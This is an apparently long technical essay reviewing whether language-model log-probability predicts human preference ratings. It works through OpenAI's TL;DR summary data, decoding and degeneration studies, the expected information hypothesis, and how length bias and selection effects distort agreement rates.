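The two sets of results differ little for ordinary summaries. OpenAI's scorers agreed with raters on 54.3% and 54.5% of pairs from its larger supervised model, and the five models that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with raters on 51.6% to 56.4% of TL;DR pairs. This similarity is partly a coincidence, because the pairs differ in kind. About 44% of the comparisons in OpenAI's list of training data for its final reward models include a human-written summary, but the agreement tables contain no such pairs.

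The real discrepancy is between these rates, which are modestly above 50%, and the 47% to 48% on RLHF samples. The lower rate on RLHF samples barely affects a test on the whole public dataset, because policies trained with reinforcement learning wrote both summaries in only about 13% of the listed comparisons. If the overall rate is 54% and the rate on those pairs is 48%, the rate on the remaining pairs is just 55%. Zhang and colleagues could therefore have obtained their TL;DR result even if base-model probability were useless for predicting choices between RLHF samples.

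The discrepancy may come from the scorers. OpenAI used models fine-tuned on TL;DRs, while Zhang and colleagues used base models about five years newer. A modern base model may capture qualities that the 2020 models missed, and its probabilities don't reflect the specific conventions of Reddit summaries. But the 2020 scorers did predict raters' choices when supervised models had written the summaries, so their quality alone can't explain why they failed on RLHF samples. They may still have contributed to the failure, because RLHF moved the summaries away from the texts they had been trained on. Running a base model on pairs from the RLHF policies alone would test this. The public data identify the source of each summary and include thousands of such pairs, enough to measure the rate to within about a percentage point.

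### Total or mean log-probability?

OpenAI doesn't specify whether its log-probabilities are totals or means, but the appendix contains strong evidence that they are totals, which tend to be lower for longer text. On Reddit posts, the summary with the higher log-probability was the longer one in only 26% to 30% of pairs. Raters leaned towards longer summaries, so using totals would make log-probability a worse predictor of their choices.

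The published rates are enough to estimate its size. Suppose log-probability told us nothing about raters' choices except through length. For the RLHF samples, raters chose the longer summary 55.8% of the time, and the 6.7B scorer gave the longer summary the higher log-probability 30.4% of the time. They would agree whenever both favoured the longer summary or both favoured the shorter one:

0.558 × 0.304 + 0.442 × 0.696 = 0.477

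The expected rate is 47.7%, and the observed one was 47.3%. The same calculation for the other sets of summaries gives:

| Writer of both summaries | Raters chose the longer one | 6.7B scorer favoured the longer one | Agreement expected from length alone | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 54.4% | 27.6% | 48.0% | 61.9% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 56.9% | 26.4% | 46.7% | 54.3% |
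| 6.7B model after RLHF | 55.8% | 30.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| 6.7B supervised model, news articles | 62.4% | 36.3% | 46.6% | 47.6% |

The calculation is rough because it uses only which summary is longer, not how much longer. But it suggests that the handicap is only 2 to 3 points and accounts for the rates below 50% on both RLHF samples and news. With mean log-probability, those rates might well have been close to 50%.

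However, length doesn't explain the decline, because using totals lowers all the rates by a similar amount. The observed rate is 14 points above the length-only figure for the small supervised model's summaries, 8 points above it for the larger model's, and level with it after RLHF.

Zhang and colleagues state that their regression uses the mean, but they define the agreement rate only in terms of a higher likelihood, which could be a mean or a total. If they used totals for the TL;DR pairs, a similar handicap may have lowered their agreement rates there.

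### Summaries that training has already selected

RLHF trains the policy to write summaries with a high reward, so the worst ones mostly disappear from its output. If log-probability separates bad summaries from decent ones but ranks the decent ones poorly, it will predict raters' choices among the supervised model's samples but not among the RLHF model's. Correlations shrink when everything in a sample has a similar score, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

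A correlation can also reverse, if the selection depends on both quantities at once. The RLHF objective does this, since it adds the reward to β times the log-probability under the reference model. OpenAI used β = 0.05 for its final policies, so one point of reward could make up for a drop of 20 in total log-probability. These are six invented summaries of one post:

| Summary | Total log-probability under the reference | Reward | Reward + 0.05 × log-probability |
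|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| B | −60 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −70 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| D | −80 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| E | −90 | 0.0 | −4.5 |
| F | −100 | −0.5 | −5.5 |

Among all six summaries, the more probable one has the higher reward in 12 of the 15 pairs, an agreement rate of 80%. A policy that optimised the objective perfectly would write A, B and C equally often and the other three almost never. In all three pairs among A, B and C, the less probable summary has the higher reward, so the agreement rate is zero, even though raters' tastes are the same. After training, the policy writes an improbable summary often only if its reward is high enough to compensate, so among the summaries it writes often, the less probable ones tend to have higher rewards. This is known as Berkson's paradox.

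OpenAI's tables allow a partial check because they also include the rate of agreement between the reward model and log-probability. For the 6.7B versions of both, the rate was 61.5% on the small supervised model's summaries, 54.5% on the larger one's and 44.7% on the RLHF model's. After accounting for length, the relationship disappears there but does not clearly reverse as it does in the example. Although 44.7% is below 50%, reward models favour longer summaries too, and length alone would produce a rate of about 46% on the RLHF samples.

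Selection by reward can't be the whole explanation, because log-probability had already lost about half of its advantage between the two supervised models, neither of which had trained on any reward. Perhaps the larger model makes fewer of the errors that a low probability reveals, such as garbled sentences or details that don't fit the post. If so, log-probability becomes less informative whenever the writing improves, whether through RLHF or by other means. The older datasets would also be a weaker guide to current models, whose answers rarely contain such errors.

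### Ratings of open-ended answers

A third body of data comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of the similarity among language models' answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success. The researchers selected 15 responses to each of 50 requests, and 25 people rated every response from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They then correlated each response's average rating with a score based on its perplexity under 56 language models. Averaging over 25 people removes most of the noise in a single person's rating.

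The correlations for individual models are mostly between 0.32 and 0.38. If scores and average ratings are both roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.35 means that the higher-scoring of two responses also has the higher average rating about 61% of the time. This is near the top of the range Zhang and colleagues found, although a single rater would agree with the score less often than the average of 25 raters does.

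Three things weaken this evidence. Many of the 56 scorers are chat or instruction-tuned models, such as Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Many such models are trained on human preferences, so their probabilities may already reflect what raters like. The correlation also appears to pool the responses to all 50 requests, and some requests may attract both higher ratings and more predictable answers. It is also unclear from the description whether a higher perplexity score means lower perplexity. That is the natural reading, but the positive correlation supports a preference for probable text only if it is correct.

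The researchers were more interested in when the correlations weaken, so they repeated the analysis on responses with similar ratings and on responses that raters disagreed about. The correlations dropped substantially in both cases, and for some models they fell to around zero or slightly below. Reward models and language models acting as judges also matched the ratings less well in these subsets. The same happened in a separate exercise in which 25 people compared the responses in each of 500 pairs. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, which avoids the pooling problem.

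This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that typicality acts as a tiebreaker among equally good answers, even though that claim seems to imply that the correlation should be strongest where quality is similar. Their regression holds correctness constant and lets helpfulness vary, while the subsets in *Artificial Hivemind* keep only responses with similar overall ratings. This removes most of the variation that log-probability was supposed to predict, so any correlation would shrink, including one that came entirely from a bias towards typical text. The subsets with high disagreement have a similar problem, because a response that divides its raters tends to get a middling average. Some are also tiny. The most restrictive one contains 15 of the 750 responses, or 2%.

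### Other tests and replications

Chen and colleagues measured 53% agreement for a base model on AlpacaFarm, which fits the same pattern. They also tested models already trained on preferences, and most of these gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of pairs. The 56% to 61% that Zhang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2 is therefore close to what many models achieve after preference training. One reason for the low rates after training is that it often fails to correct the reference model's ranking, so a low rate doesn't mean that there was little to learn.

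Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the HelpSteer regression or of the agreement rates on the four datasets. The closest thing to a critical review in this area is *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, in which Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three central results of the other study. They dispute that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters, object that the study measured similarity against too weak a baseline, and reject its conclusion that changing the prompts or sampling is not enough to restore variety. The three results do not include the correlations with human ratings, which nobody has yet challenged or confirmed.

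Replicating the work by Zhang and colleagues would be inexpensive, because the preference datasets are public and the smaller base models run on a single graphics card. The most useful version would report total and mean log-probability separately and split the TL;DR pairs by who wrote them. If the rate on RLHF samples stayed at 50% with a modern base model and mean log-probability, that would suggest selection or better writing explains OpenAI's result. If it rose to the 54% found elsewhere, the 2020 scorers or the use of total log-probability would be the more likely cause.

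## Does more probable text always please people more?

The agreement rates and regressions so far measure only whether votes rise or fall overall as text becomes more probable. Experiments from 2019 to 2022, most with GPT-2, suggest that the trend can change direction. When a model continues a web page or a story, people like more probable text better up to a point, but like it much less beyond that point. For summaries, ratings mostly rise with probability over the range tested.

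### What the most probable text looks like

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding procedure uses those probabilities to produce text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the most probable text it finds. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Nucleus sampling does the same, but only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, such as 95%.

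Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared these methods using GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web pages outside its training data and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Repetitive passages |
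|---|---|---|
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Given a news story about unicorns in the Andes, a wider beam search produced the name "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" and then repeated it until the text ended. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so the loop continues. Plain sampling instead produced incoherent text, in which the unicorns became Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge."

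Human text lies between these extremes. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a property of language rather than a defect of the model, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep choosing words that are less predictable but more informative. However, their table doesn't measure preferences.

### Where ratings turn

For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". (They are not the Zhang, Yu and colleagues who ran the HelpSteer regression.) Each prompt was the first 20 words of a web text, and each continuation was exactly 30 tokens long, so ranking the texts by total or by mean log-probability gives the same order.

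Ratings rose with a continuation's total log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. For one prompt about a company that had changed its phone menu, a continuation at −229 was a string of garbled names, one at −86 was a sensible complaint, and one at −23 copied the prompt.

The turning point is a log probability of −1.94 per token, or a perplexity of about 7. Human text in the earlier experiment had a perplexity of 12.38, which would give 30 tokens a total log probability of about −75. Ratings therefore seem to have kept rising until text was somewhat more probable than ordinary human writing, although the two experiments used different passages.

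The exact location of the turning point is uncertain, because each point on the published curve averages five texts and raters agreed only weakly. In a follow-up where raters chose the better of two continuations, their agreement had a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The turning point probably also varies by prompt, since the share of the model's samples above −58 ranged from almost none for some prompts to nearly half for others.

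Two further experiments by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues suggest that raters weren't responding to probability itself. In one, raters compared pairs of continuations with the same total log-probability. One continuation came from plain sampling and the other from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens at each step. Raters clearly preferred the lower-temperature text. In the other experiment, the researchers built a decoder that discards texts beyond the turning point and favours the most probable of the rest. It did worse than the standard methods, though it should have done well if people simply liked probability up to that point.

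### How a correlation can miss the turn

Suppose that raters' average score for a text depends only on its mean log-probability m, and that the score is 6 − 2(m + 2)². The best texts then have m = −2. Three researchers sample different parts of this invented curve:

| Mean log-probabilities sampled | Ratings | Linear correlation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5, −3.0, −2.5, −2.0 | 1.5, 4, 5.5, 6 | +0.96 | 100% |
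| −3.0, −2.5, −2.0, −1.5, −1.0 | 4, 5.5, 6, 5.5, 4 | 0 | 50% |
| −2.0, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5 | 6, 5.5, 4, 1.5 | −0.96 | 0% |

The first would conclude that people like probable text, the second that they don't care and the third that they dislike it, though all three studied the same raters. (The agreement rates leave out tied ratings.)

A regression on the difference in log-probability between two texts has the same problem, because raising a text's log-probability by 0.5 can make people like it more below the peak but less above it. The HelpSteer regression has this form, so its positive coefficient is an average over the part of the curve its responses cover. Adding the difference between the squared log-probabilities, m_A² − m_B², as a second predictor can fix this. In the example, the coefficients would be −8 on the difference and −2 on the difference of squares, which puts the peak at −8/(2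 × 2) = −2. A simpler check is to sort the pairs into bins by their average log-probability and compute the agreement rate in each bin.

A curve with a peak could also help explain why log-probability agreed less with OpenAI's raters as the models writing the summaries improved. If better models write summaries closer to the peak, where the curve is flat, log-probability would stop predicting raters' choices even if their tastes stayed the same. Grouping the public comparisons by log-probability would test this.

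### The expected information hypothesis

Why should the best text be at some intermediate probability? Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an answer from information theory. The information content of a text y is its negative total log-probability, −log q(y), where q is the model's distribution. Surprising texts carry a lot of information and predictable ones carry little. The entropy of the model is the average information content of the texts it produces by plain sampling:

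H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Their expected information hypothesis is that text people perceive as human-like usually has an information content close to the entropy. Text with much less information would seem dull, and text with much more would be hard to follow.

They illustrate the idea with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Over 100 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a log-probability of −51.1. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of −67.3, which makes it about 11 million times less probable. But so many sequences have roughly this mix that nearly every real series of flips is one of them, and all heads would look suspicious. The entropy of the 100 flips is 67.3, which equals the information content of each 60–40 sequence.

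For the main test, Meister and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to write stories from short prompts, then generated stories with several decoding methods. Five people rated each story's fluency and naturalness from 0 to 7, for 200 stories per method. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt as the average information content of 100 plain samples. The human-written story and the three top-rated ones for each prompt were within one standard deviation of the entropy significantly more often than plain samples were. Stories inside this interval also had higher average ratings than those outside it (p < 0.001).

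They repeated the analysis on summaries of news articles, using a BART model fine-tuned for that task. They plotted the information content of human-written, top-rated and bottom-rated summaries but reported no significance tests for them, so only the story results have statistical support.

Even there, the evidence is one-sided, because fewer than 5% of the rated texts had more information than the interval allows. The ratings therefore almost entirely compare stories near the entropy with stories that were too probable. Many of the too-probable stories were probably repetitive loops, which people would dislike for other reasons. Including the human-written stories also makes the test easier to pass, because a model trained to predict human text well will assign it, on average, an information content near the model's own entropy, whatever readers think of it.

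Surprisal near the entropy is also not enough to make a text good. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) describes a decoder that writes random tokens for the first 15% of a text and then chooses the rest so that its perplexity matches that of human writing. The match was nearly exact (12.55 against 12.60), but the text was unintelligible.

### Summaries and stories

How ratings relate to probability depends heavily on the task. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compares decoding methods on five tasks, with human ratings for four of them. The table gives the paper's average human scores for news summaries, and the repetition and perplexity of stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium.

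| Decoding method | Rating of summaries | Stories ending in repetition | Perplexity of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (5 partial texts) | 5.24 | 90.7% | 1.11 |
| Greedy decoding | 3.67 | 98.5% | 1.09 |
| Sampling from the 30 most probable tokens | 4.28 | 0.5% | 7.38 |
| Nucleus sampling (85%) | 3.98 | 5.7% | 6.33 |
| Plain sampling | 1.83 | 0.1% | 32.98 |

Beam search produced the best summaries, and raters preferred them to the human-written ones. But for stories, the best one from a method that seeks high probability ranked below all the sampled stories in nearly every case. An article constrains its summary much more than a prompt constrains a story, so an improbable word in a summary is more likely to be a mistake, and the text has fewer opportunities to fall into a loop. Greedy decoding is an exception, because it also seeks high probability but its summaries scored below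 those from both forms of restricted sampling.

Summaries may also have a turning point, at probabilities higher than beam search reached. Wiher and colleagues point out that finding the single most probable output is usually infeasible, so their curves don't cover that extreme. Other researchers have found that output in machine translation, where it is often an empty text. The TL;DR comparisons don't cover the extreme either, because OpenAI mostly sampled the summaries or took them from people.

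### Comparing systems is not comparing texts

Beam search beat plain sampling by more than three points on news summaries, but OpenAI's scorers couldn't predict which of two news summaries by the same model a rater would choose. These results are compatible because the first compares decoding methods and the second compares individual texts. A method that avoids garbled output will have a higher average probability and a higher average rating, even if probability is useless for ranking the texts it produces.

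Correlations between perplexity and human judgement are often of the first kind. Pillutla and colleagues compared eight systems: four sizes of GPT-2, each with plain and with nucleus sampling. Crowdworkers chose between continuations from two sources at a time, and the researchers used these choices to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each source. The rank correlation between these scores and generation perplexity was 0.81 for how human-like the text was, 0.74 for how sensible it was and 0.64 for how interesting it was.

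The measure behind these figures scores systems by how close the perplexity of their text is to that of human text, rather than by how low it is. In this experiment, both criteria give the same ranking, because all eight systems were on the rising side of the curve, with perplexities from 13.5 to 129.3, compared with 12.6 for human text.

The rated sample also included no greedy text, which had a perplexity of about 1.2. If we add the four greedy systems and assume that people would have ranked them last, the correlation between low perplexity and human-likeness changes from +0.81 to between −0.40 and −0.47. The correlation between human-likeness and closeness to human perplexity would fall less, but it would also be misleading, because greedy text's perplexity of 1.2 is closer to the human value of 12.6 than that of most of the plain samples.

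The correlation can also have a different sign across single texts than across systems, even when nothing is missing. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) generated 50,000 answers from a version of Llama 2 7B trained with RLHF, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They compared each answer's log-probability under the model before RLHF with its score from a reward model. Across single answers, the rank correlation was +0.38. Across large collections of answers, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93.

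The reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, follows from the RLHF objective. For a perfectly trained policy,

log π(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In a large sample from the policy, the average of the left side settles near a fixed value, the negative of the policy's entropy. A collection with a higher average log π_ref must then have a lower average reward. A single answer is under no such constraint and can score high or low on both.

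Neither correlation involves human ratings. The negative one has weaker support than it would if the collections were independent, because Tan and colleagues made them by resampling the same 25 sets of 2,000 answers. The positive one was calculated across answers to 1,000 different prompts, which may explain why OpenAI found no such agreement between reward and log-probability when it compared RLHF summaries of the same post.

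### Evidence from newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports some earlier findings but doesn't show how probable text is when people like it most under current models. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) used five open models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B, to measure how probable people's word choices are in fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles. The median human choice was the model's first- or second-ranked token, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally pick a very improbable word. About 18% of their choices were outside the ten most probable tokens, and 8% were outside the top fifty. Human writing therefore still isn't the most probable text under models newer than GPT-2.

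On questions with correct answers, higher probability may help only up to a point, then make little difference. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested whether log-probability could identify good answers to mathematical and common-sense questions, with a language model judging correctness. Accuracy improved quickly as the log-probability threshold rose to −2.5, then levelled off between −2.5 and −1.0. The paper concludes that probability works better as a minimum requirement than as something to maximise.

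*Artificial Hivemind* reports positive correlations that are the closest evidence for open-ended requests to recent models. If higher scores there mean lower perplexity, most of those answers are on the rising side of the curve. But a linear correlation can't show whether the most probable answers are past the peak. The study's 25 ratings per answer would be enough to plot the whole curve for each model.

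## How much of the correlation is due to length?

A text's length affects both its log-probability and how raters judge it, so length can create a correlation between the two or hide one. Longer texts have lower total log-probability but tend to have higher mean log-probability. If raters like longer text, this makes the total look like a worse predictor of their choices than it is, and the mean look like a better one. For TL;DR summaries, the distortion is probably a few percentage points at most. Nobody has reported its size for HelpSteer, which supplies the strongest published estimates.

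### Two opposite effects

Every added token lowers a text's total log-probability, but the mean per token often rises because later tokens have more context. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this second effect with GPT-2 Large on 2,786 Wikipedia passages of 3 to 481 tokens. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000. Longer passages had lower perplexities, which became fairly stable above 100 tokens.

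Those were different passages, so something other than length may explain part of the trend. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers also cut some passages in two. In one passage, a 17-token sentence about Nero's popular rulings had a perplexity of 77.3, and the 10-token sentence after it had a perplexity of 187.9. Together they had a perplexity of 60.6. The first sentence has nothing before it in either case, so the whole drop must come from the second, whose perplexity falls from 188 to about 40 when it follows the first.

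The effect should be weaker for summaries, because the post already provides context for the first word, but it may not disappear. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) quotes earlier results on question answering, where the question also provides context. Answer length had a correlation of −0.9 with a score based on the total and +0.7 with one based on perplexity. The correlations have opposite signs, as we would expect, but it is unclear whether a higher value of each score means more or less probable text.

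Here are two invented summaries of one post:

| Summary | Tokens | Mean log-probability | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −2.0 | −40 |
| B | 40 | −1.8 | −72 |

If raters choose B because it is longer, ranking the two texts by mean log-probability per token matches their choice, but ranking them by total log-probability doesn't. B's mean would have to rise to −1.0 for the totals to be equal.

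Both summaries could be typical for their length. Suppose the typical total log probability for a summary of n tokens is −(8 + 1.6n). Each token subtracts 1.6, and the start of the summary subtracts an extra 8 because it is not yet clear what the summary will be about. This formula gives −40 for 20 tokens and −72 for 40, so the difference in length alone would give A the higher total and B the higher mean.

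### Do raters prefer longer text?

OpenAI tried to limit the influence of length. It kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. It also told raters to value conciseness, but ranked it roughly fifth of six criteria in importance. Raters still chose the longer summary in 54% to 57% of TL;DR pairs.

The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries than people did. When OpenAI used its regression to compare summaries of equal length, the share of raters who preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the human ones fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

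On news articles, length explained more. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7 as a summary, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summary, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. OpenAI estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the same length, so length accounts for about 80% of the gap.

However, raters often prefer a shorter summary when it is better. OpenAI asked people to improve existing summaries, then asked others to compare each edit with the original without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the edit 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% of the time when it was shorter. The 13-point difference could come from a preference for length or from useful information in the longer edits. The larger reward model scored the shorter edits higher than the originals only 66% of the time, so it penalised brevity more than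 people did.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in three other preference datasets. They trained a reward model on each, measured how strongly its scores correlated with length among eight responses to the same prompt, and then ran RLHF.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Share of RLHF's reward gain left at similar length |
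|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

WebGPT's raters preferred longer answers about as often as OpenAI's did, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. RLHF then increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers whose lengths fell within the same 20-token range, almost none of the gain in reward remained.

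The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the supervised model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models simulating raters, and they may favour longer answers themselves. But picking the longest of eight samples from the supervised model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's, so training on length must have changed something besides length.

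*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) concludes from controlled experiments that length affects language models' judgements through the amount of information in a response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested padding by rewriting answers to make them wordier without adding substance. Reward models and language-model judges preferred the wordier version about 60% of the time. The paper's figure for people is an average across five features, including padding, jargon and vagueness, and shows a slightly negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12). This suggests that people's preference for longer text in ordinary datasets is at least partly a preference for content.

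### How much could length explain?

For TL;DR summaries, the length-only calculation used earlier for OpenAI's totals also gives a rough limit for the mean. If raters choose the longer summary 56.9% of the time and it has the higher mean in a share m of pairs, the agreement rate from length alone is

0.569m + 0.431(1 − m)

If the longer summary had the higher mean in 60% of pairs (m = 60%), agreement would be 51.4%. It would be 52.8% with m = 70%, and only 56.9% even with m = 100%. To produce the average of 53.8% that Zhang and colleagues found on TL;DR pairs, m would have to be about 78%.

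This seems too high for summaries of similar length. Under the invented formula above, going from 28 to 33 tokens raises the typical mean by only 0.04. If differences between summaries have a standard deviation of around 0.5, the longer one would have the higher mean in perhaps 53% or 54% of pairs, and length would add only about half a percentage point to the agreement rate. These estimates depend on the size of the starting penalty, which nobody has published for TL;DR summaries.

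The HelpSteer regression, which includes no length covariate, is harder to assess. Leaving one out changes the estimated typicality weight α roughly as follows:

estimated α ≈ α at equal length + c × d

Here c is the weight raters give to the logarithm of the length ratio, and d is the average change in that logarithm when the difference in mean log-probability rises by one. If raters like longer responses and longer responses have higher mean log-probabilities, c and d are both positive and the published estimate is too high. If longer responses instead have lower mean log-probabilities, perhaps because they contain more names and figures, c is still positive but d is negative, and the estimate is too low.

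Length could explain the whole estimate of 0.57 only if it were strongly related to probability. If c were 0.8, an invented value, d would have to be 0.71, which means a response whose mean is higher by one would be about twice as long on average. A starting penalty of 8 couldn't produce this relationship, because it would make the mean of a 200-token response only 0.04 higher than that of a 100-token one. That is small compared with the differences in the matched pairs, which have a standard deviation of about 0.62.

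Repetition could have a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once, average perplexity fell from 412 to 36, although a few extreme passages dominate the first figure. A long answer that restates the question or repeats a format down a list might have lower perplexity for the same reason. Leaving length out of the regression therefore probably inflates α somewhat, but we can't tell by how much from the published results. Adding the length of each response to the regression would allow us to measure this.

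### Why dividing by length doesn't remove the problem

Taking the mean log-probability per token removes the effect of length only if the typical total is exactly proportional to the number of tokens. If the typical total for n tokens is −(8 + 1.6n), the mean is −1.6 − 8/n, which is higher for longer texts because the fixed −8 is spread over more tokens.

Many multiple-choice tests have the same problem, because they score a model by which answer it finds most probable and the answers differ in length. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) shows that using the total log-probability tends to penalise long answers, while dividing it by length often over-corrects and favours them. The paper's alternative calculates each answer's probability using an explicit prior over answer lengths. This removes linear effects of length, though not necessarily nonlinear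 ones, and left less bias than either standard score across the benchmarks tested.

Dividing by characters or bytes instead of tokens corrects for differences in tokenization. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that two models can give every text the same probability and still have different means per token, because they split the text differently. But length still affects a score per byte, because the opening of a text is hard to predict and lowers the average of a short text more than that of a long one.

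Other adjustments have had mixed results. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, dividing log-probability by length raised to an adjustable power. The division helped when the correct answer was shorter and hurt when it was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. Subtracting the log-probability that the answer has without the question had the same drawback. In a test of typicality, that subtraction would also remove much of what the test is meant to measure, because a conventional sentence is probable even without the post.

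In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) estimated the correction from human judgements of whether sentences sound acceptable, using Pythia and another family of open models. A standard formula with fixed adjustments for length and word frequency over-corrected for both, and the estimated adjustments matched people's judgements better. The right correction for word frequency also differed between small and large models, so a formula that works for one model may not work for another.

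### Matching, covariates and residuals

Comparing only texts of similar length controls for length without assuming a formula for its effect. Hu and colleagues evaluate chat models this way, comparing responses within the same length interval. For TL;DR summaries, the intervals must be narrow. Even in an interval 10 tokens wide, one summary can be nine tokens longer than another, which at 1.6 per token changes the total log probability by about 14. Using such narrow intervals discards most of the data, and the remaining pairs may not be typical.

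Balancing the data is less wasteful but also less reliable. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at every length difference, the longer response was preferred half the time. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and Stack, but only reduced it from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The reward models' accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets, leaving it barely above chance on WebGPT, at 52.6%. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, attribute such losses to methods that ignore the legitimate influence of length on quality.

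Controlling for length with a covariate keeps all the pairs, but a single coefficient may not describe the effect of length. In OpenAI's ratings of news summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 1.28 points for its smaller RLHF model but only 0.14 for the human-written summaries, which were almost twice as long. The coefficient can also include the effects of other differences between writers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reduces this risk by having the same two models answer each case under three prompts that vary the length of the answer, and estimating the effect of length from those answers.

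The last option is to predict log-probability from length and use only the residual, the part that length doesn't predict. Summaries A and B both correctly have a residual of zero under the formula that generated them. But if the true relationship is curved and the prediction is a straight line, some of the length effect stays in the residual. Leaving length out of the preference model also adds noise, because raters' choices still depend on it.

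### A specification for the TL;DR test

The best main analysis combines the total with a flexible curve for length:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(b(T_A − T_B) + f(n_A) − f(n_B))

T is the total log-probability of a summary, n is its number of tokens, and f is a smooth curve that the regression estimates from the data. The coefficient b describes how the odds change with log-probability at equal length. The curve can account for any term that depends only on length, including the 8 + 1.6n above, so we don't need to know that term in advance.

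A few further checks would show whether the answer depends on the details:

- Compute the agreement rate on pairs with exactly the same number of tokens, where the total and the mean can't disagree. If lengths were spread evenly and independently between 24 and 48 tokens, one pair in 25 would qualify, or about 3,700 of the 92,858 training comparisons. That gives a standard error of about 0.8 points before allowing for repeated posts.
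- Repeat the regression with length in characters, since raters see characters rather than tokens.
- Report how well length alone predicts the choices. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that a bias shared by a score and the judgements used to test it distorts the result systematically. In their experiments on question answering, length alone competed with real measures of uncertainty when word overlap decided which answers were correct, but came last when a language model judged them.
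- Give every summary a final full stop and score it again. Wang and colleagues found that removing the last punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280, with the largest changes in short texts. Without this check, a missing full stop could count as unusual writing.

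## Is it fluency, typicality or real quality?

Even two summaries of the same length can differ in probability for very different reasons. Take a plain summary of the crash post: "Other driver was probably speeding. How do I get an investigation?" Each of these invented variants would probably be less likely under a base model:

| What changes | Variant |
|---|---|
| Grammar | "Other driver were probably speeding. How do I gets an investigation?" |
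| Word frequency | "Other motorist was presumably speeding. How do I procure an inquiry?" |
| Conventional content | "Other driver was probably speeding. My car slid 2–3 metres." |
| Accuracy | "Other driver was drunk. How do I get an investigation?" |

A rater who prefers the plain version to the inaccurate one is doing the job properly. A rater who prefers it to the one with rarer words may be biased, or may just reasonably like text that is easy to read. The version with unusual content is true, but it leaves out the question that normally ends a TL;DR of a request for advice, which makes it less useful as well as less typical. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these four cases.

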